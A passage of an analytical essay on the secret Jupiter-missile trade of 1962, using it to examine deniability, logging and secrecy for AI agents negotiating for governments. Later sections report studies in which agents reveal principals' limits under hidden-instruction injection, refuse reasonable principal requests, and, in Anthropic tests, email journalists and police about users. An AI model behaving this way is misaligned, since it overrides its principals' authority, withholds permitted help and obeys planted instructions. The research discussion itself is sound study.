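| Timing | Four to five months, the minimum the government needed | Four or five months, in a sentence that someone crossed out by hand |
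| Secrecy | The president could say nothing publicly, and only two or three others in Washington knew | Nothing |

Hershberg, in *New Evidence on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks Robert Kennedy probably crossed out the sentence himself, and calls the revised memorandum a "blatant falsification" of the historical record. But the timetable missing from its account of the first meeting appears in Robert Kennedy's other memorandum to Rusk of the same date, which describes the return of the letter. In that document, the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he wrote that there could never be "any kind of a deal" over the Turkish bases and that Dobrynin said he understood, but also that he expected to settle the problem with NATO "within the next four or five months".

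Khrushchev's letter repeats details from Dobrynin's cable, but that does not confirm the cable, since Khrushchev was relying on it. Sorensen's admission that he cut an explicit account of the deal from Robert Kennedy's memoir is better evidence. Robert Kennedy's behaviour on 30 October also suggests there was a deal. If there had been none, the president could have written back to correct Khrushchev. According to the memorandum, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that such a reply "would not make them happy", and he preferred no correspondence at all.

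Bundy and Rusk give some support to the American version. Bundy recalled that Robert Kennedy's instructions were to say there could be no bargain. Kennedy may well have said so, and Dobrynin may have left it out, since an ambassador with good news for Moscow had little reason to dwell on a disclaimer. But even if Kennedy refused a "deal", he still made an offer by naming a date for delivery.

Whatever Robert Kennedy intended, the memorandum gave Washington a dated official record that it could use to dispute any Soviet disclosure. If Moscow had published the cable in 1963, outsiders would have had to weigh one government's document against the other's. An AI agent with a complete log could not create a record like that without falsifying the log.

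### How an audience infers a deal

Most research on plausible deniability is about keeping direct evidence hidden. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, argue that governments also have to worry about audiences who ask how they got what they wanted. Their model is a game between a leader and an audience:

1. The leader is either scrupulous, and never takes covert action, or unscrupulous, and takes it when it seems worthwhile. Only she knows which she is, but the audience starts out thinking that she is probably scrupulous.
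2. She learns privately how well a public action would work and what a covert action would cost her.
3. She takes the public action, the covert action, both or neither. The audience sees only the public action.
4. The policy succeeds or fails. It can succeed because of either action, or by luck.
5. If she acted covertly, direct evidence of it comes out with a probability that Joseph and Malis call transparency.
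6. The audience rewards or punishes her, based on the public action, the outcome and any evidence. It wants to reward only a scrupulous leader.

In 1962 the covert action was the promise about the Jupiters, and the public action was the pledge not to invade Cuba. The leader's payoff is

U = y − a_c k_c − a_p k_p + βr.

Here y is 1 if the policy succeeds and 0 if it fails, r is 1 if the audience rewards her, and β is the value of the audience's approval. The term a_c is 1 if she takes the covert action, which reduces her payoff by k_c, and a_p is 1 if she takes the public action, which reduces it by k_p.

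When transparency is high, exposure is so likely that even an unscrupulous leader avoids covert action. The audience knows this and attributes an unexplained success to luck. As transparency falls, an unscrupulous leader starts to risk covert action and the audience grows more suspicious. When transparency is low, covert action is tempting and seldom leaves evidence, so a lack of evidence does little to reassure the audience. It then punishes an unexplained success as though it had seen proof of covert action.

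The leader can use a cover story, a public action or explanation that accounts for the outcome without revealing the secret. In the strict version of the model, she takes a public action that she privately knows is not worthwhile in itself, only so that the audience can credit it for the outcome. This works only if the audience is unsure how effective the action was, because taking an action that everyone knew was useless would reveal that she was hiding something. The model also implies that a public action makes the audience more suspicious at first, because it draws attention to the issue, but less suspicious once the policy has succeeded.

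Joseph and Malis's main evidence is the CIA's covert overthrow of President Jacobo Arbenz of Guatemala in 1954. The United States also put public pressure on Arbenz, and they argue that some of it was ineffective or even counterproductive. A historian who investigated the coup two years later found no proof that American officials had helped plot the invasion, and gave much of the credit to Washington's public actions. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Joseph and Malis also looked at American interventions across the Cold War. Their model predicts that governments will tend to combine public and covert action where transparency is low and to choose between them where it is high. The data fit this prediction, although the analysis was only descriptive.

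### Putting numbers on suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives an idea of how much a cover story can do. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a president will make a secret concession to end a crisis. The observer also thinks the crisis is 90% likely to end well if he makes one and 30% likely to end well if he does not. It ends well. The probability that he made a secret concession is now

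(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%.

Now suppose the president also made a public pledge, and the observer believes that the pledge alone gave the crisis a 70% chance of ending well. The calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%.

Because of the pledge, the observer now thinks a secret concession is less likely than not. The observer's suspicion is still above the original 30% and will remain so as long as they think a secret concession would have improved the odds of success.

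The calculation so far assumes that the observer learns nothing from the absence of a leak. If half of all such deals leak and this one has not, suspicion falls to about 22% with the pledge and 39% without it. If nine in ten leak, it falls to about 11% even without the pledge. When leaks are very rare, suspicion stays close to 36% with the pledge and 56% without it. The 30% starting figure may also rise, because leaders who expect their concessions to stay secret will make more of them. Leaders who use a channel that leaves less direct evidence therefore need a better cover story.

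### Kennedy's cover story

Joseph and Malis argue that the pledge not to invade Cuba did more to protect the secret than historians have recognised, because it gave Kennedy something to say when people asked about Turkey. On 28 October he telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Harry Truman that the Soviets "came back with and accepted the earlier proposal", meaning the pledge, and told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal". He told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had returned to a more reasonable position. Kennedy misled all three, but the pledge was public and gave Khrushchev a plausible reason to retreat.

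The pledge does not fit the strict version of the model well. Khrushchev had asked for it on 26 October, and it probably helped him back down, so it was more than an empty gesture. It does fit the paper's broader definition, which covers any public action that makes a secret one seem less likely. A pledge with real value is also a more convincing explanation for backing down.

Joseph and Malis also suggest that Kennedy's tough public stance was meant to persuade onlookers that Khrushchev had given in to threats. The timing fits this idea poorly, because Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, five days before he offered to remove the Jupiters, when he had no concession to hide. The idea better explains how his administration described the crisis afterwards. The later explanation that the Jupiters were removed as part of modernising US forces had a similar purpose.

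The cover story was harshest on Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who had urged Kennedy to consider a missile trade. In early December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an insider account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Kennedy's close friend Charles Bartlett. It opened with Rusk's remark that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow "just blinked". It also quoted an "unadmiring official" as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy told an aide to assure Stevenson that he had never talked to Bartlett about the crisis. Stevenson received a letter from Kennedy about the article on 5 December, according to *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022).

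The unadmiring official was probably Kennedy. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) published letters from 1964 in which Alsop's editor referred to the manuscript page where Kennedy had pencilled in the Munich quotation. Alsop did not dispute this. He replied that the president's role "must remain Top Secret", and that the manuscript, which he had sent to Kennedy as a Christmas present, had since been "reduced to ashes". Alsop's son later told the historian Gregg Herken that the line had been in Kennedy's handwriting.

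In the Bayesian example, the attack on Stevenson would affect the 30% starting figure, because a president whose own officials sneered at a missile trade as appeasement seemed unlikely to have made one. If the attack lowered that figure to 20%, suspicion after the pledge would be about 24% instead of 36%. It also damaged Stevenson's reputation, even though he had recommended roughly what Kennedy then did.

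Many people suspected a trade anyway. Joseph and Malis point out that the Democrats still gained seats in Congress at the next two elections, though in 1962 they gained only in the Senate. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), writing about covert action generally, argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". It existed in a limited form in 1962, because those who suspected a trade could not prove it.

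A cover story is of little use once direct evidence appears. In 2006 Australia and East Timor signed a treaty dividing revenue from undersea oil and gas, on terms that favoured Australia. Australian intelligence had bugged the Timorese negotiators' offices and knew the least they would accept. The Australians built up their arguments over several weeks instead of asking for everything on the first day. Their expensive lawyers and hard public bargaining also helped to explain the result, until a whistleblower revealed the bugging.

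### Signatures and deniable authentication

Two AI agents negotiating for governments would exchange text over a network, and each would need to know that the other's messages were genuine, because a forged offer or threat could be disastrous in a crisis. The usual protection is a digital signature, which the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Only someone who holds that key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

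The recipient can therefore show a signed message to anyone and prove who sent it. *HDKEM* (2026), a paper on setting up secure channels, notes that this is useful when the parties want evidence, as when a company signs a software update. When they only want a secure channel, the proof serves no purpose and can do harm. A digitally signed offer on Turkey would have given Moscow far better evidence than the letter Robert Kennedy handed back.

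Deniable authentication lets the recipient verify who sent a message without being able to prove it to anyone else. *SoK* (2018), a survey of secure email, describes it as a middle course between signing a message and sending it anonymously. In the simplest version, the two agents share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code for each message. If D's agent receives a message with a valid code, it knows that S's agent wrote it, because nobody else has the key and D's agent did not write it. An outsider who sees the message cannot rule out that D made it up.

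Cryptographers test for deniability by asking whether the recipient could have convincingly faked the conversation alone. If D can run a procedure, called a simulator, whose output an outsider cannot distinguish from a real conversation with S, then showing someone the real conversation does not prove that S took part.

A message can also be provable for only a short time. Mail servers routinely sign outgoing email to help stop spammers from impersonating people, so stolen emails often come with proof that they are genuine. In 2016 outsiders used these signatures to authenticate emails that WikiLeaks had published from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. *KeyForge* (2019) proposes email signatures that become forgeable after they expire. Such signatures would suit a crisis, because the government receiving an offer needs to know within minutes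 whether it is real, while lasting proof could embarrass the government that made it for decades.

A government whose agent uses a deniable channel can still keep and read a complete log of what the agent sent and received, but it cannot prove to a third party what the other side said. Two governments could agree on such a channel and tell their agents to use it. An agent that chose one without permission would be making a decision that belongs to its government, even if it kept a full log.

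Deniable authentication cannot always keep a third party from believing that a message is real. *From Information Theory Puzzles in Deletion Channels to Deniability in Quantum Cryptography* (2020) defines deniability as the lack of any cryptographic proof that would persuade a third-party "judge" using algorithmic evidence alone, but real judges and reporters can also use backups and testimony. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) adds that deniable messages work only if the third party does not trust the recipient. In October 1962, few people in NATO governments would have taken Moscow's word about a secret American promise. Historians, however, find Dobrynin's cable credible even though they cannot check a signature on it, because he was reporting secretly to his own superiors.

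### Hardware attestation

Special hardware can restore the proof that deniable authentication removes. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with, at least in theory. The processor can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there. Suppose S's government keeps the shared key in such an area, under a program that can check D's messages but cannot write one in D's name. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can then conclude that S did not forge the messages, so the codes become evidence against D.

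The messages D receives would look the same either way, so D's government would be in much the same position as Robert Kennedy, who could not rule out that Dobrynin was carrying a tape recorder.

Governments might want attestation for good reasons, such as proving to each other which AI model is negotiating. Two governments could agree to attest only to the model, not the conversation, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping to the agreement. A cautious government should assume that the other side may be able to prove what the government's own agent writes.

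### Do easily forged transcripts make leaks less believable?

A language model can write a convincing diplomatic exchange in seconds, so an unsigned transcript is weaker evidence than it used to be. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear if the deal is real than if it is not. The observer's suspicion stood at 36% after the public pledge. If a transcript is twenty times as likely to appear when the deal is real, its publication raises that suspicion to about 92%. If forgeries are so common that it is only twice as likely, suspicion rises to about 52%. Forgeries do not weaken a transcript with a valid digital signature, unless someone may have stolen the key.

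How well a denial works also depends on who is judging the transcript. A voter may have little evidence besides the two governments' word, but an intelligence committee could question officials and compare the transcript with other records.

Later events can also confirm a leak. If a transcript published in November 1962 had said that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within five months, it would have looked far more credible when they left in April 1963. Easily made forgeries also hurt a government that has made no concession. In the example above, a fake transcript raises suspicion of an innocent president from 36% to 52%, and he may have no way to prove that the conversation never happened.

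Calling a genuine transcript a forgery is also lying. Kennedy had officials willing to deny the trade for decades, but the rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models would forbid an agent from doing this. The agent could still decline to comment, or draw attention to a real public pledge without claiming it was the whole settlement.

### How deniable each logging arrangement is

A channel with no log is closest to the one Robert Kennedy used. It leaves the least direct evidence, although the other side may have kept a copy or used attestation. But if outsiders know that the agents keep no logs, they will learn little from the absence of a leak, and the government will depend heavily on its cover story. The government also cannot check what its own agent promised.

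A sealed log is deniable only until it opens. Even before then, it is less deniable if the operator has published or signed the hash that protects it from tampering, because anyone who obtains the log early could use the hash to prove that it is genuine. If the operator instead gives the other side an unsigned hash over a deniable channel, the other side can still check the log later but cannot prove to outsiders where the hash came from. This arrangement suits a concession that will become harmless by a known date.

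A confidential auditor is a problem for deniability whatever cryptography the agents use. Deniable authentication relies on outsiders not trusting the person who shows them the messages, but the point of appointing an auditor is that people will trust what the auditor says. If the auditor confirms a deal, people will believe it without a signature, so the deal stays deniable only as long as the auditor keeps it secret.

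A channel can remain deniable even if the government keeps a log that it can read to check its agent. If the log leaks, the government can dispute an unsigned transcript, though perhaps not if an official vouches for it. This is the best arrangement for an authorised secret concession, provided that the agents do not sign their messages and the other side does not use attestation.

A public log rules out secret concessions in the messages it covers. This can help a government with nothing to hide, because outsiders who find no deal in a complete record have good reason to think the agent did not make one. They would still have to consider whether officials had made one elsewhere. For example, if an AI agent had sent messages during the crisis of October 1962, publishing them all would not have revealed what was said in Robert Kennedy's office.

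## Trust that the other side will stay silent

A deniable channel makes a secret concession hard to prove, but it does not stop the other side from talking about it. Rivals keep a promise of silence only while each has an interest in doing so. When Robert Kennedy asked Moscow to keep quiet about the removal of the Jupiter missiles, no court or treaty could have enforced its silence.

### When silence pays

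Consider the side that receives the promise, which in 1962 was the Soviet Union. Let G be its gain from disclosing the concession, for example by embarrassing its rival or splitting the rival's alliance. Let V be the value to it of a concession that the rival has promised but not yet delivered. Let F be the value of future confidential dealings, which it would lose by showing that it cannot keep a secret. If disclosure would cancel the promise, silence pays before delivery when

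V + F > G,

and after delivery only when

F > G.

Suppose G = 3, V = 5 and F = 2. Before delivery, the side would lose 7 and gain 3 by talking, so it stays quiet. Once it has the concession, it would lose only 2 and still gain 3, so it does better by talking.

V helps keep the secret only if disclosure would cancel the promise. Bundy wrote in a memoir, excerpted by the National Security Archive, that Robert Kennedy had instructions to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". Dobrynin's cable records a request for secrecy but no such threat, though Moscow could have guessed that disclosure would cancel the promise. It is also unclear how much Khrushchev valued the withdrawal. In a volume of memoirs published in 1974, he called Kennedy's pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were already obsolete. If he thought so at the time, V was small, and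 F was the larger reason for Moscow's silence that winter.

On the numbers above, Moscow should have revealed the trade once the last Jupiter had left Turkey in April 1963, but it didn't. One possible reason is that it had little proof, because Robert Kennedy had returned Khrushchev's letter. If q is the chance that audiences would believe a disclosure, the expected gain is qG. With q = 0.5, this is 1.5, which is less than F, so staying silent is again the better choice. Deniability therefore reduces the incentive to disclose as well as the damage a disclosure would do.

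Moscow also risked angering Cuba if it disclosed the trade. It had told Castro that the missiles were there to defend Cuba, and a trade for missiles in Turkey suggested otherwise. Khrushchev was eager to repair relations with Castro and hosted him for almost forty days that spring, according to the National Security Archive's *Khrushchev Eager to Mend Relations with His Favorite Revolutionary*. If E is what Moscow would have lost by angering Cuba, Moscow does better to stay silent after delivery when F + E > qG. With E = 2, that is true even if everyone would believe the disclosure, because F + E is 4 and qG is 3. A secret that would embarrass both sides is safer than one that would embarrass only the side that conceded.

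F may also have been larger than 2. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A public quarrel over Turkey could have endangered both. It is hard to tell which of these reasons mattered most to Khrushchev.

### The nine Americans who knew

The silence condition treats each side as a single actor, but nine people on the American side could have talked. Bundy listed nine at the Oval Office meeting that settled the message, though Sorensen remembered six and Rusk wrote in his memoir that there were five. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people knew besides himself and the president. He had been at the meeting, so he probably knew that number was too low.

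Moscow could not check how many people knew, and a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each person had a 1% chance per year of revealing it, nine people would have had about a 10% chance of keeping it from 1962 until 1989, compared with about 27% for five people. The nine may have had better odds than this because they all had similar reasons to keep quiet. They agreed that evening to tell nobody outside the room, and Bundy believed that none of them ever did. He wrote that they denied a deal "in every forum", and that "in the narrowest sense" the denials were usually true.

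The US officials who knew of the secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles hid it even from the people who carried it out. McNamara put the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, in charge of the removal. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) recounts that McNamara told McNaughton not to ask why he had been given the job, because "I'm not going to tell you". McNaughton later said in an oral history interview that the operation had nothing to do with settling the crisis.

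The biggest risk on the American side was that the diary that became *Thirteen Days* described the trade. That account stayed out of the book only because Sorensen, the editor, was one of the few who knew the secret and cut the passage on his own initiative.

### How the secret came out

Castro seems to have learned of the trade by accident. In remarks from 1992, published by the National Security Archive (2024), he recalled that Khrushchev spent hours at a hunting reserve in the spring of 1963 reading him correspondence with Washington while an interpreter translated. According to one American message, the United States had withdrawn, or was about to withdraw, its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Castro knew of no public agreement to do so and concluded that Kennedy had made a concession. He asked Khrushchev to read the passage again, but Khrushchev only laughed. Castro thought it was the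 last thing Khrushchev wanted him to hear, because the Cubans were "completely against being used as an exchange token".

Castro was recalling a conversation from almost thirty years earlier, but a Soviet record published by the National Security Archive partly supports his account. On 4 May 1963, ten days after the last Jupiter missile in Turkey was taken down, he listened to translated documents on Soviet-American relations, including records of talks between Dobrynin and Rusk.

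Turkey's leaders also found out. İsmet İnönü, who had been prime minister during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that his government had learned in 1963 of an American deal with the Soviet Union. Burr and Nuti say it is still unclear how the government learned of it. *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* (Criss 1997) describes a leak in 1964, "presumably from the Soviet Embassy in Ankara", at about the time President Johnson warned İnönü that NATO might not defend Turkey if a Turkish move on Cyprus provoked a Soviet attack.

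If the embassy was the source, the timing fits the silence condition well. The Jupiters had gone, Kennedy was dead, and Moscow had an unusually good chance to turn Turkey against the United States. A quiet leak was also safer than an announcement because Moscow could deny it. According to Criss, the Turkish left believed the story wholeheartedly and cited it as evidence that the United States was an unreliable ally. The story contributed to anti-American feeling in Turkey, so part of the harm from the exposure fell on Johnson, whom Kennedy had never told about the deal.

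In the West, people who had not been told the secret gradually worked it out. Early in 1963, Italian officials noticed that the withdrawals had a deadline of 1 April, which some of them took as a clue, according to the Portside text. In 1971 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison inferred a trade from the wording of *Thirteen Days*, even though Sorensen had edited it. In his 1974 memoirs, Khrushchev said outright that Kennedy had offered to remove the missiles in Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba. He had dictated the memoirs after losing power in 1964, when he had no future dealings with Washington to protect.

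Most of these disclosures came from people who no longer had much reason to stay silent. When Dobrynin and Sorensen discussed the trade openly in Moscow in 1989, the Cold War was ending and neither government had much to lose. Khrushchev's slip in front of Castro is the exception, since he still had good reason to keep quiet.

### Can a counterpart make an AI agent talk?

AI agents could make accidents like Khrushchev's more common, because an agent may reveal a secret that its government has good reason to keep. The first danger is that the other side's negotiator, or someone posing as a legitimate contact, talks the agent into revealing something.

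*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 1,764 scenarios in which a model negotiates refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales. A simulated principal gives the model a limit, such as the lowest refund it may accept, and some facts to keep private. The model then bargains with a scripted opponent that uses tactics such as false deadlines, invented legal limits and instructions hidden in messages. Automatic checks of the log detect what the model gave away.

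Liu tested 17 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They told the opponent their principal's limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. Of all the agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Results for five of the models show that an agent can respect its principal's limit and still fail to keep it secret:

| Model | Revealed the limit | Accepted terms worse than the limit | Reached the right outcome with no breach |
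|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 2% | 1% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 48% | 1% | 40% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 80% | 3% | 6% |

A careful rule-based program obtained about 70% of the available gain on average, but none of it once Liu added a single sentence stating the limit. This is a worst case, because the scripted opponent exploits such a mistake perfectly and current models often fail to. False deadlines and invented legal limits hardly affected how often the models broke a duty, but hidden instructions raised the rate by 16 percentage points, so a hostile intelligence service would probably try hidden instructions first.

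An agent can also be too secretive. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, ran 13 models through conversations in which they had to protect a principal from a prying counterpart while still helping the principal. Nine models failed at most about 20% of the tests. Three failed more than half, mainly because they refused reasonable requests from their principal, such as summarising the principal's notes. An agent that did this in a crisis might refuse to tell its own minister what it had agreed.

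Li and Shi found that changes which reduced leaks tended to increase refusals, and argue that the trade-off is structural. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its benchmark of 10,298 examples, a second model tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts from the agent's replies, and the leakage score gives more weight to more harmful facts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11%, GPT-5.5 19%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 58%. Training Qwen3-4B against a model that attempts this reconstruction reduced its score to 19%. On Li and Shi's own benchmark, the trained model leaked slightly less than before and refused far less. It did not seem to have learned to lie instead, since its false or misleading statements were about as rare as before.

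These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent hides facts from its counterpart, but both sides know about a secret concession and must hide it from everyone else. *Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In its 80 scenarios, a model manages a company's public statements during a week-long scandal while knowing damaging facts that the public does not.

The benchmark scored 12 models, of which DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Large-3 tended to reveal such facts too early. Two Claude 4.5 models were also tried but refused the role on ethical grounds. The scoring uses a simulated share price that rewards withholding, so it cannot show whether withholding was right. But a government would want to find out about a refusal like Claude's well before a crisis.

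Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and those models may well fail less often. But keeping a concession secret would require an extremely low failure rate, because an agent that gives away a secret in 1% of conversations has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred conversations.

### Agents that report wrongdoing

An agent might also disclose a deal because it thinks the deal is wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic reported tests that gave Claude Opus 4 command-line access, instructions to act boldly, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model frequently took drastic action, which could include emailing journalists and law enforcement. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged misconduct in a range of simulated workplaces and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models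 reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the task was complex or they had obvious alternatives.

Kennedy's deal could easily have looked like misconduct to such a model. It would have had a record of the promise and might then have read McNamara's testimony to Congress that there was no trade. The secrecy was authorised, but misleading a legislature is a plausible reason to report someone.

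Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now, because its judgement is not yet reliable enough. Claude may still object or refuse to continue, so it might keep the secret but decline to draft the denial. A government can further reduce the risk of a leak by giving its agent no means of contacting outsiders. But the other government would have to take this on trust, along with the agent's model and instructions.

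### Owners, thieves and courts

An agent's owner can ask it what it knows, and a principal-transparent agent would have to answer. The right to ask passes to each successor, as does access to a log open to the president, so anyone who relies on such an agent's silence must also trust every future officeholder to keep the secret.

A secret concession could be stolen without the agent's cooperation. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. If a third country's intelligence service found a secret concession in such a database, it would not be waiting for the concession to be delivered and might have no confidential relationship to protect, so the other side's reasons for staying silent might not apply to it.

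Courts can also force companies to hand over logs. In the copyright suit that had earlier required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, a judge ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026, although the users were not parties to the case. The next month, another federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case.

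Governments have stronger defences against disclosure than ordinary users. An American administration can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. But a foreign government that negotiates through an American company's model may be exposed, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American investigators with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Each side therefore needs to know where the other keeps its logs.

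### Could software forget?

Software might be able to prove that it has forgotten something, which people cannot do. A language model does not normally learn from a conversation while it is running, so only stored text remains afterwards. As with a sealed log, the hard part is proving that nobody kept a copy. If the operator has used the conversation for training, forgetting is even harder to prove, because researchers have often recovered information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

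One proposal is to hold the whole negotiation inside secure hardware, using the attestation described earlier:

1. Both governments inspect and approve the program that will run, including the AI model and its instructions.
2. The processor attests that it is running exactly that program.
3. Each government sends in its true position, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.
4. Agents inside the protected area look for terms that both governments would accept.
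5. The program releases the agreed terms, or reports that there is no deal, and erases everything else.

*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in which each party confides in its own language model. The two models talk knowing both positions but pass only limited information back to the parties. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson et al., 2025) applies the idea to an inventor who has to reveal an invention to sell it and fears that the buyer will steal it. In the paper's model, secure hardware can remove this problem, and spending caps limit the damage if an agent makes a mistake.

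In the earlier bargaining example, the program could settle on 0.5 without D learning that S would have let it have almost 0.6. But each side learns even from a failed negotiation that the other's limit did not overlap with its own. A government could also run the program repeatedly with invented positions. If each run halved the range in which the rival's limit could lie, five runs would narrow it from a width of 1 to about 0.03. The program would have to restrict the number of runs, which is awkward in a crisis where positions change by the hour.

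The scheme also assumes that both governments trust the hardware. American companies design most of the suitable processors, and Moscow or Beijing might suspect a backdoor. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a government hosting the talks would have. The model inside must also treat both sides fairly and ignore hidden instructions in what they submit, and Liu's results suggest that many models would not. Even after the protected area is erased, each government would still have the papers it wrote while preparing its position.

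Even if all of this worked, the program could not erase the agreement itself. Someone in Washington had to remember to remove the Jupiters, and someone in Moscow had to remember to check. McNamara kept the Washington group small. McNaughton organised the withdrawal and the Air Force dismantled the missiles without knowing about the promise. But McNamara and Kennedy knew, and in December 1962 Kennedy pressed him to get on with it. Secure hardware could have erased any record of what else Kennedy might have offered, but the men who had to keep his promise would still have known about it, and that was the part NATO and Congress would have minded most.

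## Delayed implementation

Delayed implementation means carrying out a promised concession some time after the settlement. The delay makes the concession harder to link to the settlement and gives the other side a reason to keep quiet until delivery. But it exposes the side that acts first to a broken promise. By mid-November 1962 the Soviet Union had shipped its missiles out of Cuba, while all fifteen Jupiters were still in Turkey. If Kennedy had then broken his promise to remove them, Khrushchev could have complained but could not easily have put his own missiles back.

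The earlier Bayesian example, in which the observer's suspicion of a deal stood at 36% after the president's pledge, illustrates how much a delay can hide. Suppose the president now removes some missiles. If he does it within a week, the observer might think the removal ten times as likely with a deal as without one, and suspicion rises to about 85%. If he does it five months later and gives a sensible military reason, the observer might think it only one and a half times as likely, and suspicion rises to about 45%. A longer delay would hide more, but it would also leave more time for a leader to die, lose office or change his mind.

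### Why four to five months

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that his government needed at least four to five months because of NATO's procedures. But the White House did not intend to give NATO much say. *The Other Missiles of October* (Nash, 1997) quotes briefing papers from February 1963 that recommended meeting the president's obligation to the alliance's council without giving it "an opportunity for divisive discussion or action". The council met around 22 February and concluded that it did not need to approve the removal, which was an accomplished fact. Its members had first learned of the removal from Italy through the press.

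Other work did take months. A meeting record published by the National Security Archive (2023) shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were told it would take 90 days to cover the Jupiters' targets with other weapons. The Navy also had to bring submarines to the Mediterranean, and Turkey's armed forces had to agree, so officials could defend most of the timetable without mentioning Cuba.

The timetable required Khrushchev to act first. Attorney General Robert Kennedy wrote in his memorandum on the returned letter that he hoped the Turkish problem and others could be resolved "if the Cuban matter was satisfactorily disposed of".

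### When a delayed promise is believable

Let C be what it costs the conceding side to deliver, and let R be the value to it of the future dealings it would lose by breaking its word. It will keep the promise when

R > C,

and the other side can believe the promise if it has good reason to think this will still be true on the delivery date.

A cheated side might also reveal the deal. Let X be the conceding side's exposure cost and q, as before, the chance that audiences would believe a disclosure. The condition becomes

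R + qX > C.

Suppose C = 3, R = 2 and X = 4. If there is a 50% chance that audiences believe the disclosure, the left side is 4 and the conceding side delivers. If the chance is only 10%, the left side is 2.4 and the conceding side does better by breaking its promise. A deniable channel therefore makes a delayed promise less believable, because the side that made it has less to fear from exposure. By handing back Khrushchev's letter, Robert Kennedy was asking Moscow to give up some of its protection against being cheated.

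Robert Kennedy offered other assurances besides his word. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US* that Kennedy told him Rusk and Thompson would confirm the understanding if asked. Kennedy also offered to keep meeting Dobrynin privately about Turkey and other highly confidential issues. Dobrynin advised Moscow to welcome this, because easing tension between the two countries depended on settling many other questions. Both sides evidently thought R was large.

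The precedent Robert Kennedy cited began in May 1962, when the president sent about 5,000 troops to Thailand after the Pathet Lao, a communist movement, attacked in neighbouring Laos. In mid-June Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, brought Robert Kennedy a private appeal in Khrushchev's name, and the president agreed to withdraw the troops.

However, the US government had its own reasons to withdraw troops from Thailand. In late July, U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, recommended withdrawing all American ground combat forces "at the earliest possible date" in the *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*. He wanted to reduce the problem of "American presence" and keep the government's options open, and he tied the timing to how well a new agreement on Laos held up in its first 75 days. Johnson did not mention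 any promise to Khrushchev and may not have known of one.

The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that Kennedy would honor a difficult promise. But the Jupiters had little military value, so Moscow did not need much proof that he would honor one. The political difficulties were greater, and they grew as officials tried to remove the missiles without revealing why.

### Replacement instead of withdrawal

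The official explanation was that the United States was modernising by replacing the Jupiters with Polaris missiles, which submarines could fire from under the Mediterranean. This was largely true. According to figures Nash found in the Joint Chiefs' records, the Polaris was 27% more reliable and 25% more accurate than the Jupiter, and far more likely to survive an attack. Bundy recalled in the memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive that, when the orders went out, the White House added the "plausible and accurate—if incomplete" explanation that the crisis had convinced the president he did not want the missiles there.

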